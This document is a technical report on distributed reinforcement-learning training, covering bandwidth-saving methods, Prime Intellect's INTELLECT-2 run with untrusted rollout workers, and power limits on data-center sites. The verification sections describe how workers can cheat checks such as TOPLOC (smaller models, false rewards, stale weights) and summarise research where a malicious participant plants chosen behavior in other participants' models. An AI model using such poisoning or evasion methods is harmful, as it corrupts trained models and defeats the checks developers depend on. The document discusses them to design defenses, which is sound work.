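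Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), also reports a real run that trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions. It used links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second and was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In simulation, eight data centers needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. The announcement compares the 88% of useful time with 27% for data parallelism, but the 58% in the table is the fairer comparison, because the 27% is for a version that cannot continue on the remaining chips after a failure.

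DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites, but each site still needs a complete learner, which for a trillion-weight model takes at least 128 tightly coupled H200s. Other researchers split the model so that each site holds only some of its layers. Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and Epoch AI says the Pluralis method shrinks the data passing between layers by up to 100 times. Larger models suit this approach better because calculation grows faster than communication as the layers get wider. But the sites still have to exchange data during every forward and backward pass, and a trillion-weight model would be 125 times as large as the one Pluralis trained.

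### Splitting the learner in RL

DiLoCo is harder to use in RL than in pretraining because the policy generates its own training data. In Miahi and Belilovsky's setup, the rollout workers receive new weights only at the end of a round. As each learner makes local updates, it moves away from the version that generated its rollouts. A longer round saves bandwidth but makes the rollouts staler. The longest stable rounds they found had 8 local updates for the Qwen models and 4 for Llama, far below the 500 reported for pretraining.

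With such short rounds, the size of each exchange matters more. The PULSELoCo method shrinks it by applying the rounding rule from delta updates to the pseudo-gradients. After its local updates, each learner adds whatever it did not send in earlier rounds to its new pseudo-gradient. It then sends only the entries big enough to change a weight's BF16 value and keeps the rest for later. The learners average what they receive, and DiLoCo's usual outer optimizer applies the average.

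Between 3.6% and 5.2% of the entries passed this test. On the 7-billion-weight model, each learner sent 1.77 gigabytes per round, compared with 30.5 gigabytes with DiLoCo. Ordinary data parallelism would send about 244 gigabytes over the same eight updates.

The bandwidth figures follow from these sizes. If a round has 50 seconds of computation and the GPUs must be busy 90% of the time, the exchange can take at most 5.6 seconds. Sending 30.5 gigabytes in that time requires 44 gigabits a second, and sending 1.77 gigabytes requires about 2.6. According to Templar Research's *Introducing PULSELoCo*, an account of the method for a wider audience, the data sizes are calculated, not measured in an end-to-end network test. The public-internet deployment of PULSE used only its weight sync.

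The learning results are encouraging but narrow. Miahi and Belilovsky trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on the MATH benchmark, using four learners and three random seeds per experiment. PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at first, then matched DiLoCo to within the variation between seeds. DiLoCo stayed close to ordinary data parallelism in most settings. The experiments did not include larger models or multi-turn tasks with tools, which are most relevant to a frontier run.

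The 17-fold saving also depends on using standard DiLoCo, which sends 32-bit numbers, as the baseline. In pretraining, Douillard, Rush and colleagues compressed DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients to 4 bits with comparable results. If that also worked in RL, DiLoCo would send about 3.8 gigabytes in the 7-billion-weight case, about twice as much as PULSELoCo.

For a trillion-weight model, PULSELoCo would send about 230 gigabytes per learner each round if the same share of entries passed the test. Suppose each update takes 5 minutes, so a round of eight takes 40. Keeping the GPUs busy 90% of the time would require about 7 gigabits a second, compared with 120 for DiLoCo at 32 bits. Many data centers have links that fast between them, so bandwidth probably would not rule out a split learner. It is less certain whether a policy of that size would learn as well, since the largest RL experiment so far used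 a model less than a hundredth as big. Until someone runs a larger experiment, a developer who can fit the learner at one site has good reason to keep it there and spread out only the rollout workers.

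## Accepting rollouts from machines nobody vouches for

A developer who keeps the learner at one site can still let outsiders generate the rollouts on their own machines. Some may cheat to save money, and others may unknowingly run faulty software. The developer therefore needs checks that take much less computation than generating the rollouts again.

### INTELLECT-2 from start to finish

Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models and the software to train them, made INTELLECT-2. The training runs took two weeks, and the company announced the result in *INTELLECT-2 Release* on May 11, 2025.

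Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and trained it on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. A correct solution earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. Programs that passed only some of their tests got nothing, because the model might have earned partial credit by memorizing public test cases. Each prompt also specified a target length for the reasoning, and the score fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. A correct answer that missed its target by 1,000 tokens therefore scored 0.7.

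Like the learner, the validators that checked the rollouts were trusted machines. Each outside worker went through the same sequence:

1. The owner installed the worker software, which checked the machine's GPUs, memory, storage and connection and then registered it.
2. A central program, the orchestrator, sent the worker a signed invitation. From then on the worker reported at regular intervals that it was running, and received tasks in reply. If it missed too many reports, the orchestrator removed it.
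3. The worker downloaded the current weights, generated rollouts, scored them and uploaded them as a file.
4. A validator checked the file. The learner trained only on accepted files. If the validator rejected a file, the worker paid a penalty and lost its place in the run.

According to the launch announcement by Jaghouar and colleagues, a machine with four RTX 3090s was enough to take part. These consumer cards have 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 96 in total, and the policy took up 62. At 4 bits per weight, the policy would fit on a single card, but a worker that loaded that version would risk failing the checks, so the organizers' method of verifying rollouts raised the minimum hardware.

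In SHARDCAST, the system that delivered new weights, an origin server cut each version into pieces, relay servers passed the pieces on as they arrived, and the workers put them back together. Each worker chose relays at random, favoring those with high speeds and few failures, to avoid crowding the fastest one. Delivery took 14 minutes on average, which corresponds to about 590 megabits a second.

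After each download of the weights, the worker computed a checksum and compared it with the learner's. This protected honest workers, who might otherwise have been penalized for rollouts from damaged weights. If the checksums differed, the worker waited for the next version, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful. The team decided against letting workers pass weights to one another, since this would have revealed their IP addresses to strangers who might attack them.

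Every step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 tasks. In the main run, with requested reasoning lengths of up to 10,000 tokens, enough checked rollouts were ready 29 minutes after each delivery, and the learner took 21 minutes per step. Because the stages overlapped, the learner's GPUs were rarely idle.

The finished model scored about the same as the one it started from:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
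|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra problem solved. Rewards on the training tasks rose significantly, so the policy did learn from the outsiders' rollouts, but it did not learn to keep to the requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier RL, and expect larger gains from better base models or better tasks.

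INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that a learner can train on rollouts from outsiders for two weeks. It provides very little evidence about how much a model improves as more outsiders join, because the team did not compare runs with different amounts of compute. The run was also a mild test of the defenses, since the paper's acknowledgments list 18 contributors by name or account, at least one of whom was on the team.

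### What a worker can get wrong

Besides using a smaller model or cutting its answers short, a worker can skip downloads, pick easy tasks or report false scores.

| Problem | Check in INTELLECT-2 | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or compressed model | Compare internal activations; inspect token probabilities | Text from another model that the policy finds likely |
| Old weights | Compare activations with those of the assigned version | Versions that are nearly identical |
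| Chosen tasks | Recompute the assignment from a seed | Choice among several identities |
| Answers cut short | Require the length limit or a plausible ending | Long attempts that the worker abandons and replaces |
| False scores | Require values within a fixed range | Any false score within the range |
| Unusable files | Check the format | Well-formed files with bad content |

The activation check, called TOPLOC, takes the most explaining and has its own part below. The others are simple.

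The worker chooses its tasks with a random number generator, seeded with a value computed from its address, the step and the number of files it has already submitted for that step. The validator repeats the calculation to check that the worker used the right tasks. Someone with many addresses could still look for one with an easy assignment, unless new addresses are expensive.

A rollout may end only if it reaches the maximum length or the policy generates its end-of-text token. In the second case, the policy must have given that token a probability above 0.1. This stops a worker from adding an end token to a half-finished answer. A worker could still abandon every attempt that reaches 5,000 tokens and try again until it gets a short one. Each submitted rollout would look normal, but the learner would receive too few long solutions.

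The weakest check is the one on rewards. The workers calculated the rewards themselves, and the value check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe only requires each reward to be within set bounds. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task are wrong, but the worker reports a reward of 1 for one of them. Ignoring the length penalty, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about +3.9, so the learner strongly reinforces a mistake. Without the false reward, the learner would have skipped the task. The remedy is to score the rollouts again on a trusted machine. This takes little compute for mathematics problems with known answers, but scoring programs means running untrusted code, so the machine needs a secure sandbox.

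### How TOPLOC checks the computation

Generating a rollout again and comparing the texts is not a reliable check, because honest machines often produce different texts from the same weights. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference in rounding can change one token, and then all the text after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

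Cryptographic proofs can establish that a computation was correct, but they are far too slow for checking rollouts. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prepare and more than 18 days to prove.

TOPLOC, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, is a compromise. It compares numbers from inside the model and allows for rounding:

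1. As the worker generates text, it records the final activations, the numbers from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities. After every 32 tokens, it picks the 128 largest values and notes their positions.
2. It encodes the positions and values as a polynomial, a formula that returns approximately the right value for each position. The result takes up 258 bytes. Storing every activation would take 262 kilobytes for a model with 4,096 activations per token, about 1,000 times as much.
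3. The worker uploads these fingerprints with the text. They commit it to a particular computation before it knows whether a validator will check the file.
4. The validator feeds the finished text through its own copy of the policy, processing all the tokens in parallel as the learner does.
5. The validator compares its own largest activations with the worker's. It counts how many agree in rough size and measures how far the remaining digits differ. If the differences exceed fixed thresholds, it rejects the rollout.

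The fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%. They add roughly 8 bytes per token, as much as the token and its probability together, so they double the return traffic of a run that doesn't send back expert choices. Even doubled, that traffic is small compared with the weights.

In their own tests, Ong and colleagues varied the GPUs, models, prompts and number formats, and found no false alarms and no missed changes. The altered prompts included hidden instructions to always praise tacos and to advertise a vitamin mix, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026). These are large changes, though, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes to the weights are hard to detect and that 8-bit numbers leave only a small margin for detection.

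The second limitation matters a lot in RL, where so few weights change between versions. A worker that skipped a download may produce activations within the tolerance allowed for honest machines. In INTELLECT-2, skipping a download would have saved the worker about 14 minutes. Training on a few such rollouts probably does little harm, since the run already tolerated a delay. But if many workers skip downloads, the rollouts will be staler than the developer thinks.

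### How often to check

In INTELLECT-2, validators checked random subsets of the rollouts instead of every one, usually in less than a minute. This deters cheating if the expected penalty is greater than what a cheater saves.

Suppose a worker earns $R$ for each accepted file and saves $s$ by cheating on it. If a validator catches the worker, it loses the payment and a further amount $L$, such as part of a deposit. Let $q$ be the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit detects the cheating. Cheating then changes the expected profit per file by

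$$s - q(R + L)$$

The worker has no financial reason to cheat if $q$ is greater than $s/(R+L)$. The next table assumes a payment of $1 and a saving of 50 cents.

| Additional loss | Chance of detection needed | Audit rate if audits detect 80% of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 62.5% |
| $4 | 10% | 12.5% |
| $9 | 5% | 6.25% |
| $49 | 1% | 1.25% |

If getting caught means an additional loss of $9, a worker gains an average of 10 cents per file by cheating when the chance of detection is 4%, but loses an average of 50 cents per file when the chance is 10%.

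An expelled worker also loses its future earnings, but only if it can't return under another name. Since a permissionless run admits anyone, new identities may be easy to create, in which case a deposit is a more reliable deterrent. The deposit has to be large compared with the payment for one file, or the developer will need to check a large share of the work.

The compute needed to check rollouts depends on the validator's speed. Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC checks a rollout up to 100 times faster than a worker generates it. Karvonen and colleagues say that processing finished text is usually only 3 to 5 times faster than generating it. In SYNTHETIC-2, a later project that generated about 4 million samples, Prime Intellect found that checking was on average 25 times more efficient than repeating the work. These figures probably differ partly because some workers generate more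 efficiently than others. A worker with many rollouts in progress makes better use of its chips, which reduces the validator's advantage.

If checking a rollout is 4 times faster than generating it, a validator needs 2.5% of the compute that went into generation to audit 10% of the rollouts, and 25% to audit all of them. If checking is 25 times faster, those figures fall to 0.4% and 4%, so a developer could realistically audit every rollout.

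Large penalties will also drive away honest owners unless false alarms are rare. Prime Intellect reports a false positive rate of 0.000925% for SYNTHETIC-2, which is all 37 penalties divided by the 4 million samples. This counts every penalty as a mistake, and it doesn't measure how many cheaters went undetected. At that rate, an honest owner with a $9 deposit would lose less than a hundredth of a cent per file on average.

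The threat of losing a deposit doesn't deter someone who is willing to lose it to damage the model. If validators catch 5% of bad files, a saboteur gets an average of 19 accepted before being caught, and can then return under a new identity. Auditing a small share of files can keep profit-seekers honest, but to guard against sabotage the developer has to check every file.

### Checking who chose the words

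TOPLOC shows that the policy's activations match the text, but not that the policy wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a worker can take any text, run it through the correct model once, and record valid fingerprints.

Cheating this way can be profitable. Suppose generating text with a small model costs 10% as much as generating it with the policy, and processing the finished text with the policy costs another 20%. The worker then saves 70% and passes the activation check. INTELLECT-2 had a separate check on the probabilities that the policy assigns to the chosen tokens. When the policy generates the text itself, most of these probabilities are high. Text from a smaller model also contains many tokens to which the policy gives a very low probability, so the probabilities form a second cluster near zero. The check works less well if the smaller model closely matches the policy.

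Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by also fixing the randomness. To choose a token, common inference software adds random noise to each candidate's score and takes the candidate with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for candidate $i$, $g_i$ is the noise, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the noise affects the choice. If the worker and the validator start from the same seed, they get the same noise and should choose the same token.

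Suppose the temperature is 1, and candidates A and B have scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9, so their totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and an honest worker chooses B. If a worker submits A instead, the validator records a gap of 0.3. Rounding differences can change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so honest workers have few gaps, most of them tiny. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest workers matched exactly.

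The method, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprints. It distinguished a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the working memory in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also prevents workers from cheating by abandoning long attempts, because the seed leaves them almost no choice of rollout.

A permissionless run makes this harder because its machines vary. Karvonen and colleagues could not reliably detect a small temperature change in one mixture-of-experts model using their standard score when the honest machines included different GPUs. Two honest inference programs also differed about as much as a program with normal working memory and one with 8-bit. Organizers should therefore require every worker to use the same software, and ideally check each rollout on the same type of GPU. They would also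 need stricter thresholds than the paper's, which allow false alarms on up to 1% of honest batches, far too many if a single failure leads to expulsion.

To check activations, Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, which compresses all the values instead of keeping only the largest. It matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. They also found that TOPLOC's fingerprints contain more information than its fixed thresholds use. With a threshold fitted to each model, the same fingerprints detected 4-bit copies of a model within a few tokens.

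*TensorCommitments* also objects that TOPLOC inspects only one layer. A worker could make small changes in earlier layers that eventually alter an answer without showing up in the fingerprint. This takes more effort than loading a model that needs less compute, and it doesn't obviously save compute, so it is mainly a concern with saboteurs.

Prime Intellect says the first version of TOPLOC could not detect changes in how a worker chose its tokens, so the second version adds reproducible noise to detect them. The new version also covers models split among several workers. If the final output passes, every worker in the group gets the reward. If it fails, the validator replays the stages in order and penalizes the first worker whose result is wrong.

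### Other networks

In the public-internet test of PULSE, Miahi and Belilovsky used a different fingerprint, called the grail Proof. For every token, the worker compresses the 32 largest activations into a 4-byte code, which is half as much data as TOPLOC's fingerprints use. The validator adapts its tolerances to the hardware to allow for differences between GPUs.

Miahi and Belilovsky say that this check prevents workers from submitting rollouts generated with outdated weights. That would be hard to do, because successive versions of the weights are so similar. A convincing test would measure how often the check rejects rollouts from the immediately preceding version, on several kinds of GPU.

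Other networks also have no trusted learner. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a version of GRPO in which participants exchange finished answers and train on one another's. Two of the researchers work at Gensyn, which builds a network for this kind of training. The paper shows that a malicious participant can plant chosen behavior in the honest participants' models. On mathematics and programming tasks, some attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time after as few as 50 iterations.

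Two defenses stopped all the attacks except one. The first checks how probable the text is under the honest model, and the second uses another language model to judge it. The remaining attack submits needlessly long answers, which waste the other participants' compute but are hard for either defense to reject because they are correct. A length penalty like INTELLECT-2's might help, although that run's policy was slow to respond to it.

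The same problem of trust arises if outsiders also do the checking. *VeriLLM* (2025) addresses it by assigning generation and checking at random and using the same messages for both. A participant can't tell which of the two it is doing, so it can't choose to be careful in only one role. INTELLECT-2 avoided the problem by running its own validators, but this meant everyone had to trust a central organization.

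### Tasks with tools, and the return to one cluster

INTELLECT-2's rollouts were easy to verify because the policy wrote each answer in a single turn. When a policy uses tools, much of the rollout comes from outside the model. A validator can recompute the activations for a text that contains search results or program output, but this doesn't show that the tools actually returned them. A dishonest worker could invent a successful test run, and the policy's response to it would pass every check described so far.

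Repeating the tool calls takes a lot of resources and is sometimes impossible. A web search may return different results an hour later, and a program's behavior can depend on timing. In a long rollout, one different result can alter every later turn.

The developer can avoid much of this by running the environments on trusted machines, as Cursor did for Composer 2. The worker then receives each tool output from a trusted source and returns only text. The environment keeps its own record of the exchange and calculates the score, so the worker can't report a false one. But the developer has to supply the processors for all the environments, and a worker that disappears halfway through may leave its environment waiting.

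Updating the weights in the middle of a rollout also makes validation harder. If three versions of the policy generate one rollout, the validator needs all three and must know where each began. Even then, it may not reproduce the activations exactly, because a worker that keeps its working memory after an update combines new weights with results from old ones. The developer can prevent both problems by making workers finish each rollout on the version they started with, but then long rollouts become staler.

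Prime Intellect's next large model had all these features, and the company trained it on a single cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, trained for two months on 512 H200s connected at 400 gigabits a second. Some of its tasks involved searching the web, and others involved fixing software in a sandbox over as many as 200 turns. One programming environment kept more than 4,000 sandboxes running at once. Workers received new weights in the middle of rollouts, and the software discarded rollouts generated by too many versions of the model.

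INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8%, but the two runs had different base models, tasks and training methods, so the gap doesn't show that the cluster improved learning. Prime Intellect also used the cluster for supervised fine-tuning and many preliminary experiments, which gave it another reason to have all the GPUs in one place. Still, it had working software for permissionless runs and did not use it for its larger model. This suggests that, at the end of 2025, outside machines were not yet the easiest way to train a model of that size on tasks that involve tools.

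### The weights are not secret

Verification protects the learner from bad rollouts but doesn't keep the weights private. Every worker in INTELLECT-2 downloaded the complete policy, so an outsider running one could copy the policy, use it for other purposes or publish it. An outsider who saved each new version could also follow the training as it happened.

Prime Intellect intended to publish the weights anyway, so it lost nothing by sending them to untrusted workers. A company that sells access to a closed model would give away its main asset as soon as one of those workers joined. Delta updates don't prevent this, because a worker has to start from a full checkpoint. Encryption protects the weights in transit, but the worker has to decrypt them to generate anything.

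If the model were split among several workers, no single owner would have the complete weights. But the owners could pool their parts, one person could operate several machines, and generation over the internet would be very slow. Some data-center GPUs have a protected mode meant to hide data from the machine's owner. The RTX 3090s that could join INTELLECT-2 lack it, so a developer who relied on this protection would exclude most volunteers. For a closed model, the realistic outside sites are therefore data centers whose operators have signed a contract and can be sued for breaking it.

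## Judging whether power at one site still limits a run

A developer who keeps the weights in data centers under contract still has to find enough electricity for those data centers. If no single site can power a whole run, the rollout workers can run at other sites, so the site limit applies mainly to the learner. Whether that limit matters depends on how much power the largest sites have and how much the learner needs.

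Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity for computing hardware. In September 2026 the largest operating site was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts. By November, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI says about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% to a site's power needs.

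### What limits power at a site

A large data center normally must wait for a grid connection while the grid operator studies whether existing lines and power plants can serve it. In the United States, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

Texas has the most extreme queue. By August 2026, developers had asked ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90% of it for data centers. The grid's record peak is 91 gigawatts (POWER, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). Developers will probably leave much of this new demand unbuilt. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study and conditionally put 204 projects totaling 66.4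 gigawatts in the top tier (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*).

Transmission lines also limit how much power one site can get. The highest-capacity corridors in the United States, with two circuits at 765 kilovolts, carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A 10-gigawatt campus would need more than one such corridor, or its own power plants.

Generating power on site avoids the queue, but supplying gigawatts this way requires a major gas pipeline or something similar. When Epoch AI wrote its study, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 gigawatt of off-grid generation. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) later found that the largest proposals were for campuses of several gigawatts that would build and run their own off-grid supply.

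Utilities also hesitate to build for one huge customer, because they may not recover the cost if it goes bankrupt or demand for AI falls. John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, said some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 gigawatts would take some work. Grid operators now want more money up front. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), Texas asked most large projects for security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter its group study, which comes to $50 million for a 1-gigawatt site.

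One proposal would favor smaller sites. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes a plan by the Southwest Power Pool, a regional grid operator, to limit how much other customers pay toward the upgrades for each new connection. The limit would be $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, and the data center would pay the rest. A 1-gigawatt site would get at most $25 million from other customers, while 20 sites of 50 megawatts could get up to $500 million in total.

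### Pauses and new connection rules

A state can also stop connections altogether. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers in the connection process. The same day, ERCOT paused its group study and stopped letting data centers of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power. Abbott also halted environmental permits on September 21, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

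The state resumed the permits in mid-November, but National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. The grid pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power and don't connect through ERCOT. ERCOT had until December 10 to report on the audit. Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

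The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of a plan by PJM, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest and along the East Coast. PJM wanted the power to curtail large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

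In November, PJM filed a different proposal, under which it would study new loads and new power plants together in a 12-month process. A data center could also connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid is short. That option matters for RL because rollout workers are easy to pause.

### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out whether a developer could get around the power limits of a single site in pretraining, which it chose as the worst case. It picked 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity. Each plant would have a data center beside it, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of dedicated fiber would connect the data centers. Together, the sites would use 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs.

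The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. The sites use ordinary data parallelism, so they exchange gradients after every batch. Epoch AI calculated the necessary bandwidth in four steps:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, so each can take about 5 seconds.
2. If the exchange may add at most 5% to the training time, it has to finish in 0.25 seconds.
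3. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits).
4. Links of 6 petabits a second between neighboring sites can transmit this in 0.19 seconds. The signal's trip through the fiber adds 0.024 seconds, for a total of about 0.22.

The 5% is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that all computing stops during the exchange. In practice, the sites could send the gradients for some layers while they calculate the rest.

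Each link would carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits a second. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and its installation would cost only $290 million and the switches $120 million, or $410 million in total. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the servers another $150 billion.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The batch size matters most. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research suggesting that the largest useful batch grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the imagined model also needed batches that small, each update would have to take only 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds could make the run about 80% longer. More bandwidth could not eliminate this delay, because the signal's travel time alone is 9% of 0.27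 seconds.

The result also depends on dedicated fiber. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second could exchange gradients in under a second only for models of up to about 560 million weights. Previous efforts to link data centers this way involved far fewer than 23 sites. Epoch AI mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

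The power supply is less certain than the networking. The 23 plants have almost exactly 10 gigawatts to spare in total, leaving the design no reserve. The plant with the most spare capacity runs mainly at times of peak demand, when the local grid needs its power. Epoch AI says these particular plants are unlikely to be able to supply that much, and uses them only to indicate how much power might be available nearby.

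The design would survive a large error in the price of the network, but not a large error in the batch size. Epoch AI's cost assumptions do not include transceivers, the devices that send and receive light at each end of a fiber. At 800 gigabits a second per channel, the 23 links would need about 345,000 of them. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, which is four times as much as the rest of the network but less than 2% of the construction cost.

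### The same model in RL

RL needs far less bandwidth between sites. Suppose a learner trains the same 72-trillion-weight model and publishes new weights every five minutes. If a delta update is 2% of the size of the full weights, each rollout site needs a link of about 77 gigabits a second:

$$\frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bits} \times 0.02}{300 \text{ seconds}} \approx 77 \text{ gigabits a second}$$

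This is an illustration, since nobody has published results for a model near this size. The 2% is Fireworks AI's average for a model that Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes as having a trillion weights at 8 bits each. The calculation assumes the same percentage holds for a model 72 times as large with 16-bit weights. It also leaves out full checkpoints and assumes the workers keep generating rollouts during the transfer.

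The 2% may be optimistic, because Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* gives a typical range of 3% to 5%, with a full checkpoint every 25 steps. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| What each site receives | Average data per exchange | Time available | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: full gradient | 1,152 terabits | 0.19 seconds | 6,000,000 gigabits a second |
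| RL: full weights every time | 1,152 terabits | 5 minutes | 3,840 gigabits a second |
| RL: 5% delta updates, full checkpoint every 25 updates | 101 terabits | 5 minutes | 338 gigabits a second |
| RL: 2% delta updates only | 23 terabits | 5 minutes | 77 gigabits a second |

The pretraining link has to be about 78,000 times as fast as an RL link carrying 2% delta updates. Compression accounts for a factor of 50, and the longer time RL has to send each update accounts for a factor of about 1,560. So even if delta updates stopped working at this scale, RL would still need less than a thousandth of the bandwidth that pretraining needs.

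A transfer that takes the full five minutes also makes the rollouts about one update staler. Delivering the 2% delta update in one minute would take 384 gigabits a second, which is still very little bandwidth for a company that can afford the rest of such a run.

The return traffic could be larger than the weight traffic. If five sixths of the chips generate rollouts at 5% of their maximum speed, they produce about 100 million tokens a second. If the expert choices take 1 kilobyte per token, as with Composer 2's base model, all the sites combined would send the learner about 800 gigabits a second.

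Rollout sites can also be much smaller than those in Epoch AI's pretraining design. At 8 bits per weight, one copy of the model takes up 72 terabytes and fits in six of the server racks the study assumes. Each rack needs about 200 kilowatts including cooling, so a site of 1 or 2 megawatts could in principle be useful.

### When the learner alone reaches the site limit

The next table converts the learner's share of a run into megawatts, with the generation ratio measured in power.

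| Generation ratio | Learner in a 1-gigawatt run | Learner in a 10-gigawatt run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 750 megawatts | 7,500 megawatts |
| 1 | 500 megawatts | 5,000 megawatts |
| 2 | 333 megawatts | 3,333 megawatts |
| 5 | 167 megawatts | 1,667 megawatts |
| 10 | 91 megawatts | 909 megawatts |

A 1-gigawatt run would fit entirely at the largest operating site, so its learner fits there at any ratio. A developer whose best site has only 300 megawatts needs a ratio of at least 2.3 to fit the learner for that run at one site.

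In a 10-gigawatt run, the learner alone would need more power than New Carlisle has if the ratio is below about 8.6. Epoch AI's site estimates are uncertain, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 6 to 12.5. Fairwater's planned 2,263 megawatts would be enough for the learner at any ratio above 3.4. The highest ratio a developer has published for a large run is Alibaba's, at about 5. At that ratio, the learner would be too big for any site operating in November 2026, but it would fit at Fairwater if the run could use most of the campus.

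Alibaba's figure is a ratio of GPUs, though, and a GPU that generates rollouts usually draws less power than one in the learner. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) cites measurements in which inference clusters left much more of their power capacity unused than training clusters did. If a worker GPU draws 70% as much power as a learner GPU, a 5-to-1 ratio of worker to learner GPUs becomes a 3.5-to-1 ratio of power. The learner of a 10-gigawatt run would then need about 2,200 megawatts, nearly all of Fairwater's capacity.

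If a learner outgrows its site, a developer can use Epoch AI's design to spread the learner alone across several sites. If two campuses each held a complete copy of the learner and averaged their gradients every five minutes, they would have to exchange 1.15 petabits within 15 seconds to keep the delay below 5%. That would require about 77 terabits a second, or two of the fiber pairs in Epoch AI's design. More frequent updates would require faster links. The averaged update would be essentially the same as a single learner's, so learning would not suffer as it can with DiLoCo. None of the large RL runs described so far has split its learner this way.

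### Pausing rollouts when the grid is strained

Power is scarcest during a few hours of peak demand each year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they reduced their use for about 22 hours a year. That is 0.25% of the year, so the data centers would lose far less computing than they would by waiting several years for a grid connection.

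Rollout workers suit this arrangement because they work independently. The best evidence is *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which ran the learner on reserved machines and extra rollout workers on cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time. The system collected each rollout token by token, so if a worker disappeared, another could process the text so far and continue. With models of 8 to 32 billion weights, training was 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast as on the reserved machines alone, and each dollar bought 28% to 49% more training. The interruptions followed records of cloud availability, not power shortages, but a worker that loses power disappears from the run in much the same way.

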